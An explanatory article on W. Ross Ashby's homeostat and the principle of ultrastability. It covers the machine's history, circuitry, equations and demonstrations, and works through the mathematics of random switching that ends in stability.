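# Ashby's Homeostat and Ultrastability: Adaptive Goal-Seeking Without a Represented Goal

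## What problem was the homeostat meant to solve?

The homeostat was a machine of four linked electromagnetic units that could lose its balance and then recover it by changing its own connections. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) got it working in March 1948, and it became one of the best-known devices of early cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby assumed that a brain is a physical mechanism that obeys fixed laws, yet animals and people usually come to behave better through experience. He built the homeostat to test one explanation of how a mechanism could do this.

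In June 1959 Ashby wrote in his private journal that he had at last solved the problem he had set himself 31 years before, which was, roughly, "whence came the patterning properties of the nervous system". He had begun the journal, which was about the brain, in May 1928, while he was a medical student at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. He already had a degree in zoology from Cambridge, and after his medical studies he worked in mental hospitals for most of three decades. According to ashby.info's *Biography*, by his daughter Jill, the journal had no connection with his daily work and served him as a retreat from it. It eventually ran to 7,189 pages in 25 volumes, according to *The Thinking Machine* (Haug, 2016). Ashby finished the homeostat at Barnwood House, a private hospital in Gloucester, completed the book that explains it in December 1950, and spent most of the 1960s at the University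 of Illinois. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* records the economist Herbert Simon and the biologist Stuart Kauffman among the people he influenced.

### The kitten and the fire

Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, took as his standard example a kitten that meets an open fire for the first time. Nobody can predict what it will do. It may paw at the fire as if it were a mouse, crouch and stalk it, sniff at it, walk unconcernedly into it, or sit too far away and stay cold. The grown cat settles where the heat is moderate, moves nearer as the fire burns low, moves away when it burns fiercer, and jumps if a hot coal falls out. Ashby preferred this example to a published laboratory experiment because everybody knows it and nobody was likely to overturn it by finding a small technical flaw.

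Inheritance alone does not explain the change. A reflex such as coughing suits its purpose because natural selection shaped the mechanism and the animal is born with it, but the kitten's first reactions to fire are too varied to be a reflex. Ashby also gave the example of a student at a compound microscope who sees the specimen too far to the right. To centre it, the student must push the slide further right, the reverse of the usual relation between hand and eye. After a few clumsy days the student does this easily, though no one is born with a mechanism for it. Ashby also estimated that a human being has about 50,000 genes and 10,000,000,000 neurons, so the genes cannot specify every connection. At most they could fix some general rules, much as the laws of chess stay constant while the games differ, and he wanted to find those rules.

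Ashby assumed that living matter obeys the same laws as other matter and that the same state always leads to the same behaviour. He ruled out explaining an action by its later benefit to the animal, because apparent purpose was what he was trying to explain. He also left out consciousness. He thought a person's awareness more certain than any other fact, but one person cannot demonstrate it to another, and some learning evidently happens without it. Many cyclists, for example, have steered right to begin a left turn hundreds of times without knowing it.

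Ashby (1947), in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, reported that many of his contemporaries denied that a machine could be fully determinate and yet reorganise itself spontaneously. He replied that there was much evidence of both properties in the nervous system. He offered a framework more than a theory of nerve cells. In a lecture at Sussex, Di Paolo (2006) noted that this framework leaves many details open but judged it "thoroughly relevant today".

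### Variables, fields and stability

Ashby borrowed his vocabulary from dynamics, and a thermostat illustrates most of it. A *variable* is any quantity a dial could show, such as the temperature of a water bath. A *system* is a list of variables that an observer has chosen to study. This differs from the physical object, which has endlessly many variables, most of them irrelevant. The *state* of the system is the set of values its variables have at one instant.

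When the observer releases the system from some state, the variables follow a path. The paths from all possible starting states make up the *field*, Ashby's exact version of the vague phrase "how the system behaves". A *parameter* is a quantity outside the list of variables that affects how they move and can stay fixed while they do. In a pendulum, the angle and the angular velocity are variables and the length of the string is a parameter. Changing a parameter changes the field, so lengthening the string from 40 to 60 centimetres makes the pendulum take a different path from the same starting state.

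A path is stable, relative to a region that the observer has marked out, if it never leaves that region. A field is stable if all the paths in the region are stable. Suppose a thermostat holds a bath at 37°C and something warms the water to 40°C. The bath cools again, and an observer can give limits, perhaps 36°C and 40°C, that the temperature will not cross.

The cause of this is *negative feedback*. In a gas thermostat, warmer water makes a capsule swell, the capsule moves a lever, the lever partly closes the gas tap, the flame shrinks and the water cools. This is feedback because the chain of effects returns to its starting point, and it is negative because it opposes the change that started it. If one component is fitted the wrong way round, warmer water opens the tap, more gas heats the water further, and the temperature keeps rising. Ashby remarked that nobody could then set a limit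 to the rise without bringing in some outside fact, such as the melting point of the solder.

A deliberately simple equation shows how much hangs on a sign. Let $x$ be the bath's deviation from its set temperature, and suppose that the deviation changes at a rate proportional to itself:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax, \qquad x(t) = x(0)\,e^{at}.$$

Here $x$ is the variable and $a$ is the parameter. Any deviation dies away if $a$ is negative and grows without limit if $a$ is positive. Many real thermostats instead settle into a small, regular oscillation around the set temperature, which still counts as stable because it stays inside the region.

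### Adaptation as stability

Ashby needed a standard for saying that the grown cat behaves "better" than the kitten. He rejected the idea that an animal is adapted when it responds correctly to a stimulus, because "correctly" would then mean whatever the experimenter thought the animal ought to do. He started from survival instead. That also needed a definition, even though, as he observed, people already distinguish a live horse from a dead one when pricing them.

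His definition rests on *essential variables*, the quantities that must stay within limits if the organism is to live. A man will soon die if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one has little effect. An observer could find the essential variables of a species without knowing any physiology, by starting its members from many different states and watching what happens. Large changes in essential variables lead to changes in more and more other variables, until the animal is very different from what it was, while the effects of large changes in other variables pass. The line between the two groups is blurred, and Ashby was content with a rough order of importance.

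A form of behaviour is *adaptive* if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits. The clearest cases come from homeostasis, the physiologist Walter Cannon's term for the body's maintenance of its own internal conditions. The concentration of glucose in the blood, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent, and several processes oppose changes that would take it outside that range. When the concentration falls to the lower end, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, which makes the liver turn stored glycogen into glucose, and hunger sends the animal to find food. When it rises too far, the pancreas secretes more insulin, glucose passes from the blood into the liver, muscles and skin, and the kidneys excrete some of the excess.

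Ashby saw no break between these inborn mechanisms and learned behaviour. A cat by the fire keeps its skin temperature within limits, which a kitten has not yet learned to do. He also applied the idea to the parts of a motor car, arguing that the springs limit the stress on the passengers' bones and the roof keeps their skin dry. The argument is looser here, since a car also takes people to places that are worse for their essential variables, but it shows how broadly he hoped to apply the definition.

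This let Ashby equate adaptation with stability. The animal and its surroundings form a single system, because the fire affects the kitten's senses and muscles while the kitten's movements change how much heat reaches it. Behaviour is adaptive when this joint system is stable, and the region of stability is the set of states in which every essential variable is within its limits. Keeping a variable constant can require movement, as a thirsty antelope may travel a long way to keep the water content of its blood the same.

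"Adaptation" commonly means either acquiring a mechanism or using it, and Ashby distinguished the two. For example, an ancestral species that did not shiver acquired the reaction through natural selection, and an individual born with it now uses it in cold air. Learning has the same two stages within one lifetime. A kitten becomes a cat that can regulate its distance from a fire, and from then on it does so whenever it is near one. The definition of adaptive behaviour describes the use of such a mechanism, but Ashby mainly wanted to explain how an animal acquires it.

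Ashby himself had doubts about the definition. He asked whether survival should be the only criterion, which might mean calling the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes at Syracuse better adapted than Archimedes. He admitted that the question "is not easily answered" and did not try to settle it, replying that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures and that at least some human activity fits the definition. He also set aside behaviour that serves the survival of the race. This is a larger concession than it may seem, because a parent that dies defending its young fails his test even though it behaves adaptively in the ordinary biological sense. The Bactra Review's *The Self-Made Tapestry*, whose reviewer admires Ashby's work, calls his definition "more than a little Pickwickian", that is, it gives the word a private meaning. The complaint is fair if the definition is supposed to cover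 everything that people call adaptation, but the definition is adequate for the kitten, which has to get warm without burning itself.

### Why the parts cannot be right on their own

Ashby objected to the obvious plan for building a brain that learns, which is to give each part the right properties. He argued that whether a part's properties are right depends on the other parts.

Ashby imagined an engine-driver with a hand on the throttle. A red signal must lead, through eye, nerves and muscles, to a closed throttle, and a green one to an open throttle. The neurons in between have no conception of red, green, trains or accidents. Two fixed chains of cells, one running from red to the muscles that close the throttle and the other from green to the muscles that open it, would work only while the driver stayed on one side of the cab. If he crosses to the other side, the bend of the elbow that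 used to close the throttle opens it, and the same nerve impulse that was correct before is now a mistake. Chewing raises the same difficulty. A tongue movement that is wrong while the teeth are closing may be right while they are parting, so an observer who looked only at the tongue's neurons could not tell whether they were acting correctly.

The thermostat is a simple case of this problem. Its designer has to consider six effects around the loop, from the capsule's response to heat to the flame's effect on the capsule. Even when five of them are fixed, the whole may be stable or unstable depending on the sixth. Testing larger pieces separately doesn't help either, because two stable systems may form an unstable one when joined, two unstable systems may form a stable one, and the same pair may be stable or unstable depending on how they are joined. Ashby reckoned that a simple thermostat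 assembled at random would have an even chance of being stable. Stability usually requires more careful co-ordination as the number of variables grows, and a brain has no designer to provide it.

A system that has settled into one field can take on another only if some parameter changes, so learning has to involve parameter changes inside the animal. Most such changes would presumably do no good, so Ashby needed to explain how an animal arrives at useful ones when nobody is there to choose them. He asked what kind of thermostat, assembled at random, could rearrange its own parts until it held a steady temperature. The homeostat was his working example of a machine that could reorganize itself in this way.

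### Reaching an end state and representing one

Ashby allowed that any stable system is goal-seeking in a modest sense, because it responds to a displacement with movements that bring it back. When a pendulum is pushed to one side, a force pulls it the other way, and he suggested that a medieval scholar would have said the pendulum seeks the centre. He also described a system that cannot return directly. One variable overshoots its resting value, stays there while a second variable changes, and then returns. An onlooker who took the machine for a living thing might credit it with foresight, but Ashby thought it equally reasonable to say that it was blindly obeying the laws of its nature.

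A system can reach an end state without representing it. A system has a *represented goal* if some part of it stands for the target and the system uses that part to choose what it does. Nothing in a pendulum stands for the lowest point of the swing, which is where the forces balance. A thermostat with a control dial is more arguable, since the dial's position corresponds to a temperature and the heating responds to the difference between that temperature and the actual one. An observer who recorded only the variables and their return to rest could not tell whether the system had a represented goal. Ashby's definition of adaptation does not require one, so a cat that keeps its skin at a moderate temperature meets the definition whether or not anything in its brain stands for the right distance from the fire.

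## How was the homeostat built, and what did it do?

Ashby defined the kind of system he wanted before he had a machine. He called a system *ultrastable* if it changes its own field whenever its variables reach certain limits, and keeps the first field that holds them within those limits. He built the homeostat to fit this definition so that he could test what had been a purely logical argument against a real object. In January 1949, *Time* magazine compared the machine to four storage batteries set in a square, with a small magnet swinging like a compass needle over each one.

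The four boxes were identical units. The machine had four *main variables*, one for each magnet's angle from its central position. Ashby used the term for variables that change continuously while the settings stay fixed. An experiment consisted of pushing a magnet aside or altering a connection, and watching whether the magnets returned to the centre.

### One unit

Each unit turned the position of its magnet into an electric current. The magnet sat on a pivot and carried a wire that dipped into a small trough of water. Electrodes kept the two ends of the trough at different voltages, so the voltage in the water changed gradually from one end to the other. When the magnet turned, the wire moved through the water and picked up the voltage at its new position.

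The wire led to the grid of a triode valve, a vacuum tube in which a small voltage on the grid controls a larger current. Another part of the circuit supplied a constant current. When the magnet was central, the valve passed the same amount of current, so nothing flowed through the output. The valve passed more current when the magnet swung to one side and less when it swung to the other, and the output carried the difference. The output current was therefore roughly proportional to the magnet's deviation, and its direction depended on which way the magnet had swung.

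Currents could also move the magnet, through a coil beside it with four separate windings. Three windings carried currents from the other units, and the fourth carried the unit's own output. The turning force on the magnet was roughly proportional to the sum of the four currents, with currents in opposite directions cancelling each other.

Each current passed through two controls on its way to the coil. A commutator set the current's direction through the coil, and so whether it pushed the magnet left or right. A potentiometer, which works like a volume control, set the fraction of the current that got through. By adjusting these controls, an operator could make a swing to the right in one magnet push another magnet hard to the left, gently to the right, or hardly at all.

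### Four units together

Each of the four magnets responded to four currents, which makes sixteen connections. A commutator set each connection's sign and a potentiometer set its strength, so the machine had thirty-two parameters.

When the operator switched the machine on, the currents moved the magnets, and the magnets' movements altered the currents, which moved the magnets again. With some parameter settings, the four magnets went to the centre, and if someone pushed one aside, all four moved in a co-ordinated way until they were central again. With other settings, they swung away from the centre faster and faster, which Ashby called a "runaway".

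So far this is only an elaborate thermostat, and if an operator had set it badly it would stay bad. Ashby made it ultrastable by adding a *uniselector* to each unit. This was a stepping switch with 25 positions, of a type that telephone exchanges used. A switch on the front panel let the operator choose, for each connection, whether the hand controls or the uniselector should set its sign and strength. When a uniselector moved on by one position, it replaced the values of all the connections it controlled in that unit. The four uniselectors together offered

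$$25^4 = 390{,}625$$

combinations of positions.

Ashby took the values for the uniselector positions from Fisher and Yates's published table of random numbers, so he chose them without regard to whether they would work. When one setting failed, the next was different but no more likely to be right. Nothing random happened in the machine while it ran. Once Ashby had wired the components in place, each position had fixed values, and the positions always followed one another in the same order. He counted eight variables in the complete machine, four magnet deviations and four uniselector positions, and pointed out that their values at any moment were enough to determine its later behaviour.

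The homeostat's actions were just as predetermined as a calculating machine's. The difference was that nobody had worked out beforehand which setting would suit a particular disturbance, and nobody had to intervene to find it. This qualifies the contrast Ashby drew for *Time*, that calculating machines carry out orders in complicated but predetermined ways, whereas the homeostat took action on its own.

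A uniselector moved only when its own unit's magnet had deviated by about 45 degrees. The output current then became strong enough to close a relay, which powered the uniselector. Ashby called a state of the main variables that sets off such a switch a *critical state*, and he called a variable that stays constant and then jumps, like the values on the uniselector, a *step-function*. Inside the 45-degree limits, the magnets could move quite freely without changing any setting. The machine depended on this, because otherwise the slightest push would have destroyed a good setting before that setting could correct anything. Haug describes the machine as cycling through its table for as long as the output was not zero, which is stricter than the actual rule.

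The timing also mattered. While the relay stayed closed, a separate device interrupted the circuit at regular intervals, so that the uniselector moved about once every two or three seconds. A magnet that has run out to 45 degrees needs time to come back, even under a suitable setting. If the uniselector moved too soon, it would discard that setting before the magnet had returned inside the limits, and if it waited too long, a bad setting could do serious damage. Ashby mentioned the interrupting device in his main description of the machine, but he did not give the interval or explain that a delay between trials was essential until three chapters later. Besides supplying the random numbers, he had chosen the limits and the length of each trial to suit the speed of the magnets.

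### The equation of the machine

Ashby gave the machine's equation of motion in the mathematical part of his book. Let $x_i$ be the deviation of magnet $i$, and let $a_{ij}$ be the effect of unit $j$ on unit $i$, with its sign set by the commutator and its size by the potentiometer, or both by the uniselector. If all four units are identical and every effect is proportional to its cause, then

$$m\frac{d^2x_i}{dt^2} = -k\frac{dx_i}{dt} + c\sum_{j=1}^{4} a_{ij}x_j .$$

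Here $m$ is the magnet's inertia, $k$ is the friction of the water, and $c$ is the strength of the electrical part, which depends on the valve and the voltage across the trough. The left side describes how the magnet's speed changes. The right side adds the drag, which opposes the movement, and the push from the four currents.

The inertia is a nuisance, because a magnet with momentum can be at the same angle on two occasions and do different things next. Ashby therefore considered what happens as $m$ becomes very small compared with the friction. The speed of each magnet then settles almost at once at the value where drag balances the electrical push, so that

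$$k\frac{dx_i}{dt} = c\sum_{j=1}^{4} a_{ij}x_j .$$

If time is measured in units of $k/c$, the constants disappear and leave

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_{j=1}^{4} a_{ij}x_j .$$

Now the four positions alone determine what happens next. The equation applies between switches. When a uniselector moves, some of the $a_{ij}$ jump to new values, and the magnets continue from their current positions.

For a single unit this is the thermostat's equation again, $dx/dt = ax$, and the sign of $a$ decides everything. Two units are more interesting. Suppose that each one opposes its own deviation, so that $a_{11}$ and $a_{22}$ are negative. By a standard test for equations of this form, the pair is stable if

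$$a_{12}a_{21} < a_{11}a_{22}.$$

The right side is positive. If the two cross-effects have opposite signs, the left side is negative and the pair is always stable. If they have the same sign, a push on one magnet returns through the other as a further push in the same direction, and the pair is unstable if the cross-effects are strong enough. Reversing either connection can therefore make a stable pair unstable, and reversing the other as well makes it stable again.

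The real machine had some inertia, so soon after recording that it worked, Ashby (1948), in *Volume 11 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, asked how closely its behaviour matched its settings and looked for a way to measure its friction. He concluded that its behaviour would approach the theoretical form if the ratio of friction to inertia was made large enough. The water in the troughs, which carried the voltage, also provided this friction, slowing the magnets enough for the simple equation to be a fair description of them.

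### Three demonstrations

Ashby recorded his experiments as tracings. One line followed the magnet, and another showed a stroke each time the uniselector moved. The operator tested whether a setting was stable by pushing a magnet to one side and letting go.

The simplest demonstration used one unit, with its output connected back to its own magnet through the uniselector. The first setting was stable, and the magnet promptly returned to the centre when the operator displaced it. The operator then reversed the polarity of the connection, so that the current that had pushed the magnet back now pushed it further out. When the magnet passed the critical state, the uniselector moved one position. The new value suited the reversed connection, and the magnet returned to the centre. The operator then reversed the polarity again, which made this value unstable. The next three positions were also unstable,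 and the magnet returned only at the fourth. If half of the 25 positions had the right sign, a run of three failures would occur about one time in eight, so the difference between the two searches is unsurprising.

Ashby next connected two units so that each affected the other. He controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand and left the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 to the uniselector. The pair was stable at first, and in the tracings an upward movement of magnet 2 produced an upward movement of magnet 1. Ashby then reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, which caused a runaway. One step of the uniselector restored stability. An upward movement of magnet 2 now produced a downward movement of magnet 1, so the uniselector had reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, compensating for Ashby's reversal. In the equation, Ashby had changed the sign of $a_{21}$ and the uniselector had changed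 the sign of $a_{12}$, which made their product negative again. When Ashby made a second reversal, the uniselector took three steps to reach a compensating change.

Ashby explained how the homeostat differs from an ordinary stable device by comparing it with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. A correctly connected automatic pilot corrects a roll to the right by moving the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings, to roll the plane to the left. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, the automatic pilot makes every small roll worse and goes on doing so "to the very end". A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but only until the deviation set the uniselectors moving. The first suitable value would then bring the plane level and keep it level. Ashby admitted that his machine was not well suited to the job and would need a gyroscope. The aeroplane would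 also have to survive the search, since three failed settings, at two or three seconds each, would mean six to nine seconds of the controls making matters worse.

For the last demonstration, Ashby wanted a disturbance he had not allowed for in the design. He joined three units, confirmed that they were stable, and tied the front two magnets together with a light glass fibre so that they could move only as a pair. This made the system unstable. The uniselectors began to step and eventually reached a setting at which the three magnets were stable with the fibre in place. Ashby does not say how many steps this took. When the operator gently removed the fibre, the system became unstable again.

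The equation shows how this can happen. While the fibre holds, $x_1$ and $x_2$ move together, and the pushes on the two magnets add up. In an invented case where $a_{11} = -3$, $a_{22} = +1$ and the magnets have no other connections, the combined effect is $-2$, and the tied magnets return to the centre. Once the fibre is gone, magnet 2 runs away. The uniselectors had found a setting that was stable for the three magnets with the fibre in place, which did not guarantee stability without it. Ashby wrote that the new values "took notice of" the constraint and used it to maintain stability. In plainer terms, the machine had stopped switching while the fibre was there, so the setting had never been tried without it.

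Ashby said that he had thought of such complications only after the machine was complete, and the dates support this. The index to his journal places an entry on the homeostat's reaction to a constraint, probably this experiment, among the last pages for 1948, about nine months after the machine first worked.

Each of these results is a single tracing that Ashby offered as typical. The tracings show that the machine could recover from a reversal or a constraint, but not how often it did so or how long it usually took. The experiments are also more modest than the figure of 390,625 might suggest, because none used all four units, and in those with one or two units the uniselector controlled only one connection and had 25 positions. The fibre experiment is the most impressive of the three because the experimenter had not planned for the fibre and did not know in advance which setting would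 work.

### Construction and reception

According to the British Library's *Pioneering cybernetics* (2016), Ashby had by 1936 conceived of a machine that would reproduce the brain's adaptive behaviour. The homeostat itself first appears in his journal ten years later. Haug quotes an entry of 19 November 1946 in which Ashby says that he has been trying to develop "further principles for my machine", which suggests that he had already been working on it for a while. At about the same time, he described the basic unit as a milliammeter, an instrument for measuring small currents, with several coils and a needle that would dip into a trough and control a valve. The finished units worked in the same way.

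Ashby could not start building the homeostat until late 1947, when Denis Bannister became his laboratory assistant at Barnwood House. According to ashby.info, their main work was on enzymes, and they built the homeostat in their spare time over about three months. They used four former Royal Air Force bomb control units and had help from Graham White of the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol. Ashby recorded success on 16 March 1948, after wiring mistakes, a short circuit that burned out part of the machine, and a delay while they fitted fuses everywhere. "After all the trouble, it works", he wrote. People later said he had built it on his wife's kitchen table, but their daughter dismisses the story, saying that the kitchen had no room for a table and that her mother would never have allowed it.

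The first published account of the homeostat was an article called "Design for a Brain", which ashby.info lists in the 1948 volume of *Electronic Engineering*. It came out in December, a little over three years before the book of the same name. Newspapers covered the machine immediately. *The Herald* gave it more room on its front page than the naming of the four-week-old Prince Charles, and a radio broadcast followed on 29 December. In January 1949, *Time* reported Ashby's opinion that the homeostat was the closest thing to a synthetic brain so far designed by man. That line has been quoted more than any other from the coverage, and many later accounts mistakenly attribute the opinion to the magazine. Ashby disliked the attention, according to the British Library.

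Early in 1949 Ashby was already noting ideas for a new, faster homeostat, but Bannister later confirmed that only one was built. It was very heavy but travelled a good deal. Ashby showed it to the Ratio Club, a dining and discussion group of young British researchers, and in 1952 to the ninth Macy conference on cybernetics in New York. He took it to California in 1955 and to the University of Illinois in 1961, where he left it when he retired in 1970. According to ashby.info, a flood apparently damaged it soon afterwards.

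### Turing's suggestion

Ashby built the homeostat against the advice of the mathematician Alan Turing. In November 1946 Turing was working on the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), an early digital computer at the National Physical Laboratory. He wrote that Ashby should do his experiments on the ACE "instead of building a special machine" (Turing, 1946).

*The Action of the Brain* (Greif, 2018) quotes the letter in which Turing said that he was more interested in modelling the brain than in the practical uses of computing. He thought the ACE could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them" in the way Ashby had described, and he had been hoping to make it do so. Nobody would have to alter the computer's design, because a general-purpose machine can in theory model any other machine, given suitable instructions.

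Ashby came to agree that the ACE could imitate the homeostat, writing in his 1948 journal that it could do so "if the operator knows the trick". He also wrote to tell Turing that the homeostat was finished. According to a summary of this letter on Archives Hub, he compared the two machines and said he thought the ACE could imitate his. He could hardly have denied it, because the equation, a list of 25 settings for each unit, the 45-degree limit and the length of the pause describe the homeostat almost completely, and a digital computer can work through all of them.

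Greif argues that a physical machine that worked in real and variable conditions was the best evidence for Ashby's model, because Ashby was studying how organisms cope with their surroundings. He adds, following the historian Peter Asaro, that the choice to build one also depended on what equipment was available. The glass fibre shows one advantage of the physical machine. Ashby only had to attach a fibre and watch what happened, whereas someone adding one to a simulation would first have to work out how it changed the equations.

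Much later, a small robot combined the two approaches. Battle, in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, used a digital processor to solve Ashby's fuller equation for two units, much as Turing had proposed, and used the results to drive two motors. Photocells measured the light from a single lamp, and the program drew a new random setting whenever the light fell too low. Battle kept Ashby's pause, giving each setting a three-second trial, and counted a setting as stable if it lasted twenty trials, or one minute. His simulations had suggested that two units would be enough, and the physical robot found a setting that kept it circling the lamp in reverse about once every 6.7 seconds. Many of the other stable settings made it spin on the spot, which also kept the light constant.

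## Why does random switching end in stability?

The homeostat's uniselectors supplied new values without regard to whether they would work, yet in each of Ashby's demonstrations the switching ended at a stable setting. An unstable setting drives the magnets to the point where the switch moves and replaces that setting. The switching stops only at a stable setting, which keeps the magnets away from that point.

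### The principle of ultrastability

The machine's settings determine its field, the set of paths the main variables follow. Ashby pointed out that the field also affects the settings, because it determines whether the variables reach a critical state, at which a setting jumps. He drew three fields with the same critical states. From a random start on one side of those states, the variables always reach them in one field, never in another, and about half the time in the third.

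If the field leads the variables to a critical state, a setting jumps and the field changes. These changes can stop only when a field takes the variables, from wherever they are, along a path that meets no critical state. Ashby called this a *terminal field*. If critical states surround a region, only fields that keep the variables inside it last. The principle of ultrastability is that the system discards any field that leads to a critical state and keeps the first that does not.

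Stated this way, the principle is close to a truism, and Ashby refers in his preface to "the truism that the unstable tends to destroy itself". It becomes informative when applied to a real system, which must have critical states in suitable places and enough different settings to try.

Critical states are common. A fuse has one at the current that melts it. A strand of elastic pulls in proportion to its stretch until it snaps, and then it stops pulling. Ashby observed that almost any machine will break if its variables go far enough from their usual values. The homeostat is unusual because it switches to another setting when a variable passes its limit, whereas most machines would stay broken.

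A system also needs only a few switches to have many settings. With $n$ two-way switches it has up to $2^n$ combinations, so ten switches give over a thousand and twenty give over a million. Ashby imagined a man who used ten new fields every second, day and night, for seventy years without repeating one, and thirty-five switches could supply that many.

Ashby illustrated the process with two main variables, so the system's state is a point on a flat diagram and the critical states form a ring around the permitted region. The point starts inside the ring, and the first field carries it to the edge, where a setting jumps and the field changes. From there, the second field carries the point to another critical state, and a setting jumps again. The third field has a stable resting state inside the region, but the path from the point's current position leads further out, so this field is replaced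 too. In the fourth field, the path from the same position leads inward to a resting state. The point meets no more critical states, so the fourth field remains.

The process discarded the third field even though it would have been satisfactory if the system had started from a different state. Each trial tests only the path from the state in which the last failure left the system.

Whether such a system seems to change spontaneously depends on which variables the observer lists. An observer who includes the switch positions finds a single field that never changes. One who records only the main variables sees them behave in one regular way for a time and then, apparently spontaneously, in another. In his 1947 paper, Ashby gave the example of an electric switch, whose conductivity can only be zero or some fixed value. He thought that people who called living things determinate and people who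 called them capable of spontaneous change could both be right, because they had different lists of variables in mind.

### Two feedback loops

In the second edition of *Design for a Brain* (1960), Ashby described ultrastability as two feedback loops. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* quotes his definition. In the primary loop, the environment and a "reacting part" of the organism continuously affect each other through the senses and muscles. The second loop runs from the environment through certain continuous variables to the *step-mechanisms*, the new edition's term for components that jump from one value to another. The step-mechanisms change only when the continuous variables pass outside given limits. They act as parameters of the reacting part, so changing them alters how the organism responds to its environment. The second loop works intermittently and much more slowly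 than the primary one.

For the kitten, the primary loop is its continuous interaction with the fire. When the kitten's skin gets too hot or too cold, the slower loop changes some connection in its nervous system, and the kitten reacts to the fire differently from then on.

The essential variables, such as skin temperature, trigger these changes. The 1952 edition included them among the main variables and placed the critical states around their normal values. The 1960 description separates them from the part that produces behaviour. In the homeostat, the same quantity, the angle of a magnet, governed the currents from moment to moment and closed the relay when it became too large.

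In his lecture, Di Paolo described what he called the realistic case, in which only the environment affects the essential variables. A kitten's nervous system then changes the temperature of its skin only indirectly, by moving the kitten nearer the fire or further away. Shivering, which warms an animal from within, also fits this case if the muscles count as part of the environment. Ashby was willing to treat even the spinal cord, muscles and bones as part of the environment of the cerebral cortex.

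The two loops deal with different kinds of disturbance. Small pushes to the variables are frequent, and the fast primary loop corrects them without changing the setting. Occasionally the conditions themselves change, as when Ashby reversed a connection, and then the setting may have to change too. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), which applies the idea to computer memory, warns against using the same signal to drive both loops. The slow loop should respond only when an essential variable leaves its limits, and should keep any setting that works. That setting stays in place even after the original disturbance has gone, though the glass-fibre experiment showed that it may then no longer work.

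In an ultrastable system, neither loop changes the limits on the essential variables, so every setting has to keep those variables within the same limits. *Allostatic Control Systems* (2026) uses this as its main distinction between Ashby's scheme and systems that also regulate their own targets.

### A reversal in numbers

The smallest useful example has two variables. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be deviations from a central position, in degrees, and suppose that

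$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -0.6x_1 + ax_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = bx_1 - 0.6x_2 .$$

Each variable opposes its own deviation with a strength of 0.6. The environment fixes $a$, the effect of $x_2$ on $x_1$, and a switch sets $b$, the effect of $x_1$ on $x_2$. When either deviation reaches the limit of 45 degrees, the switch draws a new $b$ at random from $-1$, $-0.5$, $0.5$ and $1$. It draws again after each trial that leaves a deviation outside the limit.

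Between switches, the solutions of these equations grow or shrink at the rates

$$\lambda = -0.6 \pm \sqrt{ab}.$$

If $ab$ is negative, the square root is imaginary, which means that the variables oscillate while their deviations die away. By the same test as for two units of the homeostat, the pair is stable whenever

$$ab < 0.36.$$

| Value of $b$ | Result when $a = 1$ | Result when $a = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
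| $-1$ | Stable | Grows at rate 0.4 |
| $-0.5$ | Stable | Grows at rate 0.11 |
| $0.5$ | Grows at rate 0.11 | Stable |
| $1$ | Grows at rate 0.4 | Stable |

Suppose the system starts with $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, so that it returns to the centre after any small push. Then a change in the environment reverses $a$ to $-1$. The product $ab$ changes from $-1$ to $1$, and the system becomes unstable.

If $x_1$ is at 1 degree and $x_2$ at $-1$ when this happens, each deviation grows in proportion to $e^{0.4t}$. They reach 45 degrees when

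$$t = \frac{\ln 45}{0.4} \approx 9.5.$$

For those 9.5 units of time, the switch does nothing while the system steadily worsens its own position. Then the switch draws a new $b$. If the value is $-1$ again, or $-0.5$, at least one deviation remains outside the limit and the switch draws again. Either positive value makes $ab$ negative, so the variables return to the centre and $b$ no longer changes.

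The new sign of $b$ compensates for the new sign of $a$, just as the uniselector compensated for Ashby's reversal in his experiment with two units. The switch stopped at a positive value of $b$ because the negative values kept sending the deviations out of bounds. It has no connection with $a$, so the system did not diagnose the fault, although an observer might suppose that it had.

These equations have an exact solution between jumps. Ashby knew of no single formula for the full machine's behaviour, because its settings change abruptly.

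### How many trials does the search take?

In this example, two of the four values are stable after the reversal, so each draw has a probability of one half of ending the search. In general, let $p$ be the probability that a new setting is stable, and let $M$ be the average number of new settings up to and including the successful one. The system always makes at least one trial. With probability $1-p$ the trial fails, and the system is back where it began, with an average of $M$ trials still to come. So

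$$M = 1 + (1-p)M, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad M = \frac{1}{p}.$$

Ashby obtained the same result by adding up the chances of success at the first trial, the second, the third and so on. For the two-variable system, $M$ is 2. If one setting in a hundred were stable, $M$ would be 100.

The number of trials in a search varies widely around the average. When $p$ is one half, about one search in 32 fails at its first five trials. When $p$ is one in a hundred, about 37 per cent of searches are still running after 100 trials. A single long search is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with the machine.

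The rule holds if every trial has the same chance of success and the result of one trial does not affect the next. A random draw that can repeat a value meets these conditions, provided that each trial lasts long enough to identify a stable setting. If the switch in the example never redrew the value that had just failed, the first new trial would draw from three values, two of them stable, and the search would be shorter.

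Each of the homeostat's uniselectors went through its 25 positions in a fixed order, so its draws were not independent. Suppose that one uniselector controls the only connection that matters, that its current position has failed, and that half of the other 24 would work. Averaged over all possible orders of those 24, the search takes 25/13 steps, or about 1.9, which is very close to the 2 that the rule gives. The approximation is worse when good positions are scarce. If only one of the 24 works, the search takes 12.5 steps on average, compared with 24 for independent draws from the same positions. The fixed order is faster because it doesn't repeat a failed position until it has gone through all the others.

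The value of $p$ depends on the environment as well as the machine. In the two-variable example, $p$ is one half for either sign of $a$. If $a$ were weakened to 0.3, the product $ab$ could never exceed 0.3, so every value of $b$ would be stable and no reversal would trigger a search. Usually $p$ also falls as a system gains variables, and the resulting delay in large systems is a serious objection to the whole scheme.

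### What the second loop adds to an automatic pilot

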